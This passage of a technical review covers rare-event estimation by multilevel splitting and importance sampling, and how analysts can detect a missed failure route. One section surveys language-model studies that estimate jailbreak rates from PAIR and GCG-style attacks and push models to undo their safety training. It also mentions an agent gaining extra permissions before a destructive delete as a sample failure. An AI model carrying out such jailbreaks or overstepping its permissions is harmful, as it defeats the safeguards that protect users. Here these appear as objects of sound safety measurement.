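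Researchers continue to apply AMS to new problems. *Does rare, noise-induced, bypass transition in plane Couette flow bypass instantons?* (2024) uses it to study how random disturbances change a fluid's flow, with a score that reduces the whole velocity field to a number between 0 and 1. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) uses it to price financial contracts that depend on rare events. In molecular simulation, *Approximating committor functions* (2026) describes AMS alongside methods for learning a better score.

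*Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) defines both the starting region and the target region as ranges of the score. With these definitions, no failure can score below the last level, but apparent bias is still possible.

### What makes a missed route more likely

The first factor is the number of routes. When the two linked switches had a single route, the choice of score made little difference, but problems can occur even with one route, as they did in the queues with a slow first server.

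When there are several routes, how the score changes along each one has the largest measured effect. At β = 10, using the distance from the left well as the score instead of the horizontal position multiplied q by almost 900.

Rarity has a smaller effect over the range Bréhier and colleagues covered. Between β = 8.67 and β = 10, the failure probability fell by a factor of 27, but q fell by only about half when the score was the horizontal position and hardly changed when it was the distance. As β increases, the upper route also accounts for a larger share of failures, so missing it causes a larger error.

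The effect of replicas is harder to separate from that of runs. Bréhier and colleagues note that many small runs can proceed in parallel, so they finish sooner than a few large ones for the same total computation. Choosing small runs for this reason assumes that the variance depends only on the total number of replicas over all runs, which is true for an ideal score once the runs are large enough. The results for alumina suggest that it may not be true for other scores. Forty runs of 200 replicas, 20 runs of 400 and ten runs of 800 all use 8,000 replicas, but the half-widths of their intervals were 29, 29 and 18 per cent. Pigeon and colleagues conclude that extra replicas helped more than extra runs in this case, although an interval from ten runs is uncertain.

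Runs with more replicas are also more likely to contain both routes. Bréhier and colleagues note that every run contains both when there are enough replicas, but Rolland and Simonnet's results imply that the number required can grow exponentially with β.

The amount of randomness in the system also matters. A new branch differs from its parent only because of new random kicks, so if these are weak, the branch tends to follow its parent's path. In the molecular simulations of Pigeon and colleagues, a friction setting controls the strength of these kicks. They recommend a value near the top of the range in which the rate stays the same, because the branches then explore more varied paths.

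None of these studies measures how often published estimates have missed a route. The experiments on test systems cannot provide this figure, because the experimenters chose systems and scores that would show the effect. Most applications cannot provide it either, because they use splitting when no other method can supply the correct answer.

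## What studies of language models show so far

Five studies from 2026 estimate how often language models produce rare outputs, and two of them use splitting. Parulekar and Liu use it to estimate the probability that a model chooses a particular token (a word or part of a word). *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules.

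The other three studies do not use splitting. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare event analysis of large language models*, explore complete outputs with a Markov chain. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model to make the failure common and then reweight the results, which is a form of importance sampling. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine reweighting with extrapolation. These methods have no levels, but they can also miss a form of failure and give an estimate that is too low.

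| Study | What varies at random | Method | Rarest events | Source of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parulekar and Liu | The input text | Splitting on the model's internal state | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | The mix of ordinary users and attackers | Splitting with a learned score | About 10⁻⁵ | Success rate of recorded attacks, scaled down |
| Dorman and colleagues | The output | Markov chain over complete outputs | – | No independent values for the rarest outputs |
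| Yang and colleagues | The output for a fixed prompt | Reweighting | 10⁻⁹ | The model's own next-token probabilities |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | The output for given prompts | Reweighting and extrapolation | About 10⁻⁵ | Plain sampling |

### Two ways of applying splitting

Parulekar and Liu give a small language model random text and estimate the probability that a target token becomes the model's top prediction for the next token. Their method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), works on the model's activations, the 512 numbers the model uses to rate every token. The score is the target token's rating minus the highest rating of any other token, so a score of at least zero counts as failure.

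A run starts with 2,000 activations from random inputs. At each level, it keeps the highest-scoring 40 per cent and copies them until there are 2,000 again. A Markov chain then moves each copy for 900 small steps, rejecting any move that would take its score below the level. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. Whether the chain accepts other moves depends on the probability distribution assumed for the activations. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does.

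Parulekar and Liu tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, with up to 256 target tokens for each of eight kinds of input text. The probabilities treated as true lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and came from a benchmark by Wu and Hilton (2025), who had counted each token's appearances over 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many inputs, so the benchmark value has a standard error of 48 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at 10⁻⁷.

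The comparison included three other methods. Two of them, ITGIS and MHIS, search for input texts that produce the token, but for the rarest tokens they often find none and return zero. The third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits observed activations into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent. It avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The GA-AMLS estimates are closer to the truth overall, but their errors vary more from token to token.

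Which method comes out best depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss function that makes this choice explicit. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5 they cost the same, and above 1.5 underestimates cost more. With ε close to zero, the formula gives these losses:

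| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The average losses over the eight kinds of input text show how the ranking changes.

| Layers | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
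| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

GA-AMLS has the lowest loss when the loss weights overestimates and underestimates equally, although QLD's is nearly as low in the two-layer model. The advantage of GA-AMLS comes mainly from the rarer tokens. When the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily, QLD has the lowest loss in all three models because it rarely makes large underestimates. The highest average loss for GA-AMLS at α = 2 is 152,000, in the two-layer model on input text that the benchmark labels "hex". The loss from an underestimate cannot exceed the factor by which the estimate is too low, so at least one of these estimates was more than 150,000 times too low.

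In practice, an analyst cannot use the loss function to detect such an estimate, because calculating the loss requires the true probability. The function is useful for comparing methods on benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues had to learn a score from examples because no simple formula measures how far a conversation is from a jailbreak. A second language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, estimates the probability that each response is unsafe, and a response counts as a jailbreak if that probability is above 0.80. The program compresses this second model's internal state for the response to 64 numbers. The score that worked best, PC1, is the response's position along the direction in which these numbers vary most.

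The attacks come from PAIR, a procedure in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites its request, here for 20 turns. Wang and colleagues recorded 2,016 such conversations, about half of them with harmful aims. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the attacks succeed, so jailbreaks are rare overall only under the assumption that a small fraction η of all users are attackers. If η is 0.001, the overall rate is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

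Splitting estimates the probability that the score exceeds a threshold, which is not quite the probability of a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues convert the first into the second by multiplying it by precision divided by recall. Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. The ratio simplifies to the number of labelled jailbreaks divided by the number of labelled responses above the threshold. The correction therefore leaves out any form of jailbreak that the analyst has not already collected.

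With PC1 as the score, the estimates differed from the reference values by an average of 2.6 per cent for η from 0.001 to 0.1. But the reference values are uncertain by about 28 per cent, so Wang and colleagues claim only agreement within that uncertainty. The reference values come from the same kind of recorded attack as the score and the correction, so this test could not have revealed a form of jailbreak missing from the records.

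A separate test on images of handwritten digits used a better reference, the failures counted over a million random alterations of each image. Five learned scores had average errors about 400 to 500 times smaller than an older version of subset simulation did. However, the average failure probability was 0.004, and the learned scores needed about 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image, compared with a million for plain sampling. This is good evidence that a learned score can work, but not that it works for very rare failures.

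### Errors that repeat from run to run

Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times for each of 264 tokens. The five runs usually agreed closely, with a median standard deviation between runs of at most 0.10 on a log₁₀ scale (a factor of about 1.3) in each combination of model and input text. The average error for each token varied far more, with a standard deviation between tokens of 0.7 to 3.1 on the same scale (factors of 5 to more than 1,000). Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2 per cent of the total variance.

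An analyst with only the five runs for one of the badly underestimated tokens would therefore have seen a precise but very wrong estimate. Apparent bias would look the same, but Parulekar and Liu attribute the error to the fitted distribution of activations, which would make it a true bias. Two sets of measurements support their explanation.

The Markov chain accepted close to the intended 57 per cent of its moves, even in runs with severe underestimates. The scores of its copies became nearly independent of their earlier values within about 9 to 13 of the 900 available steps, so the copies did not simply stay where they started. But these measurements would be just as good if the copies moved freely within one region of activations and never reached another region that also produces the token.

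The second set of measurements varied the fitted distribution for 12 tokens on the "hex" text. With a normal distribution, 92 per cent of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The share fell to 50 per cent with ten degrees of freedom, 8 per cent with the usual five, and zero with three. Fewer degrees of freedom make extreme values more likely. The share also fell from 8 per cent to zero when the distribution allowed many activations to be extreme together. These results are strong evidence that the distribution matters, although 8 per cent is a single token and each token had only one run. Missed regions could still be a second cause, because making extreme values more likely also helps the chain move between distant regions.

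More runs could help separate the two explanations. Five runs have a 95 per cent chance of finding a region at least once only if each run has a 45 per cent or higher chance of finding it.

Wang and colleagues found errors that larger samples did not remove. One of their scores, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a response lies from the centre of the known failures. It had worked well on the digits, but with jailbreaks its estimate was about 0.7 times the reference value, with samples of both 20,000 and 500,000. In 56 of the 64 dimensions, the distance mostly magnified noise. They describe even the 0.7 figure as a coincidence, because the responses the score picked out were generally not jailbreaks.

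SCARCE, unlike AMS, also uses the score to define the event whose probability it estimates. A poor score can therefore change the average estimate, and the proof that AMS is correct for every score does not rule this out.

The correction for precision and recall can introduce a similar error. Wang and colleagues applied the PAIR correction to GCG-style jailbreaks, which add an optimised string of text to the request. With η = 0.001, the estimate was 0.58 times the target value. After they recalculated the correction from labelled GCG-style examples, the estimate was 1.03 times the target.

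With η = 0.0001, the old correction gave 0.81 times the target from a sample of 20,000 and 0.60 times from a sample of 200,000. The larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. This is the clearest example in these studies of an estimate that is too low because the attack has changed. The error showed up only with labelled examples of the new attack.

### What the SCARCE guarantee bounds

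SCARCE comes with a theorem about the running estimate at each level. Let p̂_l be the estimate after level l, and let P_l be the product of the true success rates for the levels that the run has chosen so far. For any δ between 0 and 1,

P(p̂_l ≥ P_l/δ at any level l) ≤ δ

The result follows from Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of values. With δ = 0.05, the estimate has at least a 95 per cent chance of never reaching 20 times P_l, even if the analyst stops the run early after looking at the results.

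The theorem limits only overestimates. Rearranged, it states that the true value is greater than δ × p̂_l. Markov's inequality gives the same kind of lower bound, but this one holds at every level at once. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe the reported probability as "a statistically valid upper bound", but the theorem gives no upper bound.

The theorem's main assumption is also one-sided, since it requires the estimated success rate at each level to be no higher, on average, than the true one. A method that always returned zero would meet this assumption and satisfy the theorem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the small bias from adaptive levels need not be downward, so the assumption needs checking even for the lower bound.

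When the score is used as a proxy for a jailbreak, the bound applies to the probability of a high score. It also applies to the probability of a jailbreak only if the correction for precision and recall is right. With the old correction in the GCG test, an estimate of 0.58 times the target or lower would still have been consistent with the theorem.

### Under-coverage in importance sampling

Yang and colleagues name a closely related problem in importance sampling. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains an altered copy of a model to produce the rare event more often. It then samples outputs from the copy and gives each output y that contains the event the weight

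w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

where p(y) is its probability under the original model and q(y) its probability under the copy. Outputs without the event count as zero, and the estimate is the average over all the samples. It is unbiased if the copy can produce every output that contains the event.

Under-coverage means that the copy gives some of these outputs too little probability compared with the original model. Such outputs have very large weights but rarely appear in the sample. Suppose a model has two forms of failure with the same probabilities as the routes in the earlier two-route example, 10⁻⁶ for the ordinary form and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the hidden one. Suppose also that the altered copy produces the ordinary form half of the time and the hidden form once in 100,000 outputs.

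In a sample of 1,000 outputs, about 500 contain the ordinary form, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. There is a 99 per cent chance that none contains the hidden form, in which case the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true value, with a standard error of only about 3 per cent. In the other 1 per cent of samples, a hidden failure with a weight of 0.4 raises the estimate to about 4 × 10⁻⁴. These typical and exceptional values match those in the splitting example.

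A common way to check the weights is the effective sample size, which falls when a few weights are much larger than the others. If all the failures in the sample are of the ordinary form, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues use it to adjust the training but warn that the observed weights cannot confirm that failures that have not appeared are covered. In a toy example, they estimated a measure of coverage from small samples. Most samples missed the poorly covered region, so the estimates made the coverage look much better than it was.

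The training needs a signal that guides the copy towards the event, like the score in splitting. Yang and colleagues keep this signal separate from the definition of the event and argue that it should above all have high recall, meaning that it should be high for every form of the event. Rewarding harmless outputs as well wastes samples, but ignoring a form of failure can cause under-coverage. They suggest rewarding a necessary condition for the event. For example, if the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, the signal could reward the delete command alone, because every such failure includes it.

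In most of the tests, the event is that a chosen token appears anywhere in a short output. Its true probability can be calculated very accurately by adding up the chance of the token at each step until it first appears. Every ordinary output contributes to this reference value, even if the token is absent. For the rarest events, the standard error of the reference value was 0.74 per cent for GPT-2 Small and 1.32 per cent for Gemma-2, the two models tested.

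For events with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. With 128 outputs per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95 per cent of the estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events. Missing one of the ways the token can appear would have lowered the estimates relative to the reference, which covers all of them. However, the training signal raised the token's probability at every position, so the test was favourable to the method.

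Yang and colleagues chose this measure of error because the more common mean squared error can hide the problem. When each error is divided by the true value and squared, an underestimate adds at most 1 to the total, even if the estimate is zero, while an estimate 100 times the true value adds 9,801. If the rare high estimates are missing from the test, the mean squared error looks small.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with that of Dorman and colleagues, which makes local changes to complete outputs and uses a score to help accept or reject them. Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events with a known probability below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching isolated groups of outputs by small steps. Because they developed a rival method and used their own test events, the comparison may understate what Dorman and colleagues'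 method can do on the scores it was designed for. This failure is at least easier to notice than missing one group of outputs among several.

Reichherzer and colleagues provide more direct evidence that failures that take several forms are harder to estimate. They study failures that safety training has made rare. Their program compares the probability of each possible next token before and after this training, then pushes the model in the opposite direction until the failure is common. The strength of this push is α, where −1 is the trained model, 0 is the original model, and larger values go beyond the original.

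In their main example, the model Qwen3-8B should compare two secret codes in a way that does not leak information through the time taken. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. The program calculates how fast the probability of each failed output changes with α, and the average over the failed outputs gives the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate. The estimate at another strength β is then

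P̂(β) = P̂(α) × e^((β−α)s)

The same outputs also provide an importance-sampling estimate. In 37 of 41 test cases, the ALE estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from independent plain sampling. The method needed up to about 1,000 labelled outputs for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁵.

Reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions, where the failure takes a single form. For longer functions, the failures take several forms that the altered model does not always reproduce, and reweighting made some large errors that extrapolation avoided. But extrapolation can still miss a form, because it also relies on the failures in the sample. If the push makes one form 100,000 times as common and leaves another unchanged, nearly all the sampled failures are of the first form. Both methods then estimate only that form's rate, so their agreement would not show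 that the estimate covers every form.

### Whole trajectories of an agent

None of these studies estimates the probability that an agent fails at some point during a long task. Parulekar and Liu study the choice of one token and leave failures over whole trajectories to future work. Yang and colleagues study outputs of up to 50 tokens, and Reichherzer and colleagues study short pieces of code. The attacks in Wang and colleagues' data last 20 turns, but their program estimates the rate separately for each turn, from the judge's internal state.

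A brief literature search found no study that applies multilevel splitting to whole agent trajectories, though a longer search might find one. The nearest method for text is sequential Monte Carlo, which also copies promising partial outputs and drops others. Zhao and colleagues trained a function to guide this process. According to Yang and colleagues, applying it directly to a rare event would require examples in which the event occurred, which are hard to obtain.

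Splitting should be easier to apply to plain text than to an agent. A language model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, so a program can restart exactly from a partial output by copying the text, without restoring files or outside services.

Choosing a score is difficult in both cases. The ideal score is again the committor, but Yang and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation of a partial output, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. Learning the committor from ordinary outputs is no easier, because almost none of them contain the event.

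Yang and colleagues' test events would still be well suited to measuring apparent bias in text generation, because their true probabilities are known to within about 1 per cent. A program could split partial outputs using good scores and deliberately poor ones, then count how often the runs miss a form of the event. None of the five studies includes such an experiment.

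## Checks that can reveal a missed route, and where they fail

Outside test systems, the true failure probability is unknown, so an analyst has to check for a missed route in other ways. We can judge these checks on the earlier worked example because all its numbers are known. Its true failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶, but 99 per cent of runs contain only the ordinary route and give an estimate of about 10⁻⁶.

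### Repeating the run

The simplest check is to compare several independent runs. In the example, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all ten runs return the low value, so their agreement is weak evidence that no route was missed.

Repeats are more informative if the analyst also calculates how much they should scatter. Wadman, Crommelin and Frank (2014), in *A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets*, used a variant of splitting that simulates each stage until r trajectories have reached the next level. If the chance of reaching the next level does not depend on where a trajectory entered the current one, the relative variance over m levels is at most

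((r−1)/(r−2))ᵐ − 1

A larger variance means that the entry state matters, and so that the score treats unequal states as equal.

Wadman and colleagues tested this on a particle that moves along a line with two wells, one on each side of zero. The particle starts in the left well, and failure means going far enough out on either side within a time limit. In the first version, ten million plain trajectories gave estimated probabilities of 3.5 × 10⁻³ for failure on the right and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for failure on the left. The score was the particle's progress towards whichever side it had come closer to reaching. They then raised the barrier between the wells and moved the failure thresholds. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates over 1,000 runs, relative to the true probability.

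| Barrier height | Largest scatter if the entry state does not matter | Observed scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 18% | 26% |
| 2.4 | 20% | 35% |
| 3.1 | 29% | 66% |
| 4.5 | 31% | 119% |

Normal scatter between runs is only weak evidence that no route was missed, although excess scatter is a good warning. A typical run in the worked example has about 100 entries to the level and 10 failures, so its estimate should scatter by about √(1/100 + 1/10), or 33 per cent. Runs that contain only the ordinary route scatter by that much, so they pass the test. The estimates for Rolland and Simonnet's particle also showed normal scatter when nearly every run missed the upper route.

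More starts help more than repeats do. A run with 100,000 starts and 100 copies per entry still simulates about a million continuations, but it has a 63 per cent chance of containing a hidden entry. If it contains exactly one, about 40 of that entry's 100 copies fail, along with about 10 copies on the ordinary route, so the estimate is about 50/10⁷, the true value. If a continuation takes a tenth as much computation as a whole trajectory, this run needs about twice as much computation as the original.

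### Comparing different scores

The average is correct for every score, so if two scores give different answers, at least one of them needs more runs. Bréhier and colleagues recommend using several scores and adding runs until their confidence intervals overlap. They also recommend varying the number of replicas and the number replaced at each iteration. Lelièvre (2021), in *Sampling problems in computational statistical physics*, gives the same advice and suggests treating the score as another numerical parameter of the simulation.

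In the worked example, suppose the hidden route first passes through an unusual state that one start in 100 reaches, and one in 1,000 of those trajectories goes on to the level. A second score has a level at the unusual state and makes 1,000 copies of each trajectory that reaches it. In a run of 1,000 starts, about ten trajectories reach the unusual state, and their copies produce about ten hidden entries. With ten more copies at each hidden entry, the estimates from such runs are about 4 × 10⁻⁶, with a scatter of about 45 per cent. Ten runs give an interval of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, far above the first score's interval of 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

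When two scores give different estimates, the higher one usually deserves more weight. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate is five or more times too high in at most 20 per cent of runs, but it can be five times too low in almost every run. In this case the second score's estimate is also slightly low, because splitting on that score makes no copies on the ordinary route and usually misses it.

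The comparison fails when the scores all miss the same route. This happens easily in Bréhier and colleagues' example of a particle with an upper and a lower route. The table gives the average estimate for each score, leaving out the 1,000 highest of six million runs. A set of a few hundred runs would usually give an average close to this.

| β | Failure probability | Distance from left well | Closeness to right well | Horizontal position |
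|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.67 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 9.33 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Estimates from the last two scores agree to within 15 per cent at every temperature, but at β = 10 both are too low by a factor of more than six. An analyst who compared only these two would have missed the error, because both scores favour the lower route even though they look different. Comparing them with the distance from the left well reveals the error, because that score also rises on the way to the upper pass.

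Symmetry can also hide a missed route. With the two linked switches, a score based on x alone would favour one route, and a score based on y alone would favour its mirror image. Both scores would give the same typical estimate, and if each usually missed the other's route, that estimate would be too low by half. Recording which route each failure took would reveal the problem.

Overlap can also be meaningless if one interval is very wide. A single very high estimate can widen a score's interval so much that it extends below zero and overlaps almost any other interval. The analyst should therefore require the intervals to be narrow as well as to overlap.

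### Tracing ancestry and routes

A program can number the starting trajectories and give every copy its parent's number. Counting the distinct numbers among the final replicas shows how many of the original trajectories still have descendants.

The two surviving ancestors in Bréhier and colleagues' run of 20 replicas look alarming, but an ideal score would have done no better. With n replicas, one replaced at each iteration, the new replica and its parent share an ancestor from then on. If the score is ideal, any two replicas are equally likely to be this pair, so tracing backwards, two given lines of descent merge at each iteration with probability 2/(n(n−1)). This is the Moran model of population genetics. A run has about n × ln(1/p) iterations, so when n is several times ln(1/p), the number of surviving ancestors is about

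n / ln(1/p)

With 100 replicas and a failure probability p of 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹, only about four ancestors survive. With 1,000 replicas and a p of one in a billion, just under 50 do. Results at lower temperatures suggest that p was on the order of one in a million in the run of 20 replicas, for which the exact calculation gives an average of 1.7 surviving ancestors.

The number of distinct ancestors is still useful, because it limits how much a run can reveal about the mix of routes. If 100 final replicas descend from four ancestors, and each ancestor represents an independent failure, there is a 32 per cent chance that all four miss a route that accounts for a quarter of failures. Even if all 100 replicas took the same route, that is then no stronger evidence than four independent failures by that route.

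In the worked example, the ancestry of a run that misses the hidden route looks healthy, because its ten or so failures descend from nine or ten different starts. In the rare run that finds the hidden route, about 4,000 of the 4,010 failures descend from a single start. Many failures from one ancestor may therefore mean that the run has found an important route that too few trajectories enter.

It also helps to record which route each trajectory is on when it reaches each level. Wadman and colleagues did this for the first version of their particle on a line.

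| Level | Hits on the left | Hits on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 33 |
| 2 | 8 | 92 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 |

Two-thirds of the trajectories that reached the first level were on the left, but none of them led to a failure. Such a large shift between the first level and failure shows that the score ranks the routes badly, but the analyst can see it only if the run contains both routes, which happens in only 1 per cent of runs in the worked example.

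An analyst who knows that there are several routes can give each one its own score and runs. Wadman and colleagues did this for the two directions in which their particle could move along a line. One set of runs used progress to the right as the score and ignored the left threshold. A second set used progress to the left and ended any trajectory that reached the right threshold, so that no trajectory was counted twice. The sum of the two estimates is unbiased. For the two lower barriers, the variance of both estimates stayed within the theoretical limit. For the two higher barriers, the variance of the right-hand estimate exceeded its limit by 3 and 14 per cent, whereas the variance with the single score was 5 and 15 times the limit.

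Separate runs work only for routes the analyst has already listed. Wadman and colleagues assume that the separate parts of the failure region are known. This is reasonable for an example they mention, a power line that overloads when the power fed in at its two ends differs too much in either direction, but less so for a system whose failures nobody has yet catalogued.

### Looking at the largest estimates

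If a few runs account for most of the average, the analyst has too few runs. The analyst can check this by sorting the estimates, calculating the share of the total that comes from the highest ones, and plotting the running average against the number of runs. The table gives this share for the highest 100 of six million estimates in Bréhier and colleagues' experiment.

| Score | β = 8.67 | β = 9.33 | β = 10 |
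|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from left well | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Closeness to right well | 67% | 79% | 92% |
| Horizontal position | 60% | 80% | 77% |

With an ideal score and the same number of replicas, the log-normal formula gives a share of only about 0.01 per cent at β = 10. By this measure, the best of the three scores is far from ideal but clearly better than the other two.

A sudden jump in the running average can also show where the missing probability lies. Bréhier and colleagues kept a separate average for the upper route. With horizontal position as the score, it jumped at the same runs as the overall average. An analyst who sees a jump should therefore look at the trajectories in that run before suspecting a bug.

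This check gives no warning before the first jump. If ten runs in the worked example all follow only the ordinary route, the highest supplies about 15 per cent of the total, which looks normal. If one of the ten contains a hidden entry, that run supplies about 98 per cent. With 300 runs, the top three would typically supply about 80 per cent. The check works well once a set of runs includes some rare high estimates, but apparent bias is worst when the set includes none.

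### Setting aside plain trajectories

Plain trajectories do not depend on a score, so they can limit the probability of failure by routes that nobody has thought of. Suppose that n independent plain trajectories produce no failure. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this result would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 100,000 trajectories and no failure, the upper bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵.

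In the worked example, 100,000 plain trajectories take about as much computation as one splitting run. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of them fails. In that case, the upper bound on the failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is correct but six times the true value, and it does not contradict the splitting estimate of 10⁻⁶.

The other 39 per cent of the time, there is at least one failure. A single failure is weak statistical evidence against the splitting estimate, because at least one would occur about 10 per cent of the time even if 10⁻⁶ were correct. But the analyst can inspect the failed trajectory. Four in five failures take the hidden route, and one such failure is enough to show that the route exists. The chance of seeing at least one hidden-route failure among 100,000 trajectories is 33 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent takes about 750,000 trajectories.

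Splitting runs can supply some plain trajectories without extra simulation. In AMS, the n replicas at the start of each run are complete plain trajectories. With fixed levels, the program can mark one copy at every split before simulating it. Following the marked copies from each start then gives a plain trajectory. Ten runs of the worked example contain 10,000 such trajectories, which give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability if none of them fails.

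Plain simulation can also reveal errors that several scores share, as it did when Lopes and Lelièvre used the same starting states in every run. Their two scores agreed, so comparing only the scores would not have revealed the error.

Plain sampling is a weak check because it seldom reaches rare failures, which is also why analysts use splitting. Suppose splitting gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹ and the analyst can run only 100,000 plain trajectories. If none of them fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 30,000 times the splitting estimate. A missed route could have any probability between the two. Plain sampling also uses the same simulator, so it shares any mistake in it, such as a wrong distribution of inputs.

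### Planting a known failure

Testers can also add an artificial failure with a known probability and check whether the method recovers that probability. For an AI agent, testers could put a faulty script in a folder that the agent opens in about one task in 1,000, and set how often the script causes the failure. The program counts the planted failures separately from the natural ones.

The result depends on how the planted route's failure probability is divided between entering the route and failing once in it. The four planted routes below all have the same failure probability as the hidden route, 4 × 10⁻⁶. The last column is for ten runs of the worked example, each with 1,000 starts.

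| Probability of entering the route | Probability of failing from there | Expected entries in ten runs | Chance that all ten runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.04 | 1 | 37% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 90% |

A tester who planted only the first route would estimate its probability well and might conclude that the method works. The real hidden route would remain undetected, because starts enter it 1,000 times less often. Planting several routes is more useful because it shows where detection begins to fail. In this case, ten runs have a 95 per cent chance of finding a route only if at least one start in about 3,300 enters it.

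Planting a failure of known probability also tests for some kinds of true bias, such as mishandled ties or the loss of failures that score below the last level. If such a bias were present, more runs would not bring the estimate any closer to the known probability.

A planted-failure test covers only routes that resemble the planted ones. The tester has to imagine an unusual route to plant, and the routes that matter most may be ones that nobody imagined. The person who chooses the score should not know where the planted failure is, because a score designed with it in mind will make it too easy to find. The planted failure must also be rare enough not to disturb the rest of the run. In AMS, planted and natural trajectories share a fixed number of places, so a planted route that is too successful could push out the natural ones.

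### Improving the score

The checks above can reveal problems caused by a poor score. A score closer to the committor would reduce these problems, and one way to get such a score is to learn it from earlier runs.

AMS produces suitable data for this because every simulated trajectory, including the discarded ones, has a weight that makes weighted averages over all of them correct. Lopes and Lelièvre used these weights to approximate the committor of their molecule. An analyst can divide the states into small cells, calculate the weighted share of visits to each cell that later lead to failure, and use this share as the next score. A neural network can replace the cells when the state has many dimensions. In 2021, Lelièvre listed adaptive computation of the score as work in progress. He also listed as an open question how quickly AMS loses efficiency as the score departs from the ideal.

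A learned score can miss the same route as the runs that trained it. Ten typical runs of the worked example produce about ten million continuations, all on the ordinary route. A model trained on them might give a hidden entry, which it has never seen, the average chance of failure, 10⁻⁵, although the correct value is 0.4. The next runs would then score hidden and ordinary entries equally, as the first runs did, and training on more runs of the same kind would not help.

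The solution is to train on states that the runs did not reach by themselves. The committor depends only on the state, not on how the system got there, so an analyst can construct an unusual state and simulate from it directly. Ten continuations from the hidden entry would include at least one failure 99 per cent of the time. This would show that the score should rise as the system approaches such a state, but not how often the system enters one. The analyst still has to think of the state and be able to construct it.

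Dean and Dupuis take a theoretical approach and give a condition that a score must meet for splitting with fixed levels to remain practical as failures become rarer. Let n measure how rare the failure is, for example the length at which a queue overflows. The chance of getting from state x to state y falls roughly as e^(−nJ(x,y)), where J(x,y) is the cost of the cheapest path between them. Now write the score as a remaining cost S(x), which is high at the start and falls on the way to failure. If a trajectory moves from x to y, the levels make about e^(n(S(x)−S(y))) copies of it. The condition has two parts:

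- S(x) ≤ 0 for every state in the failure region
- S(x) − S(y) ≤ J(x,y) for every pair of states outside the safe and failure regions

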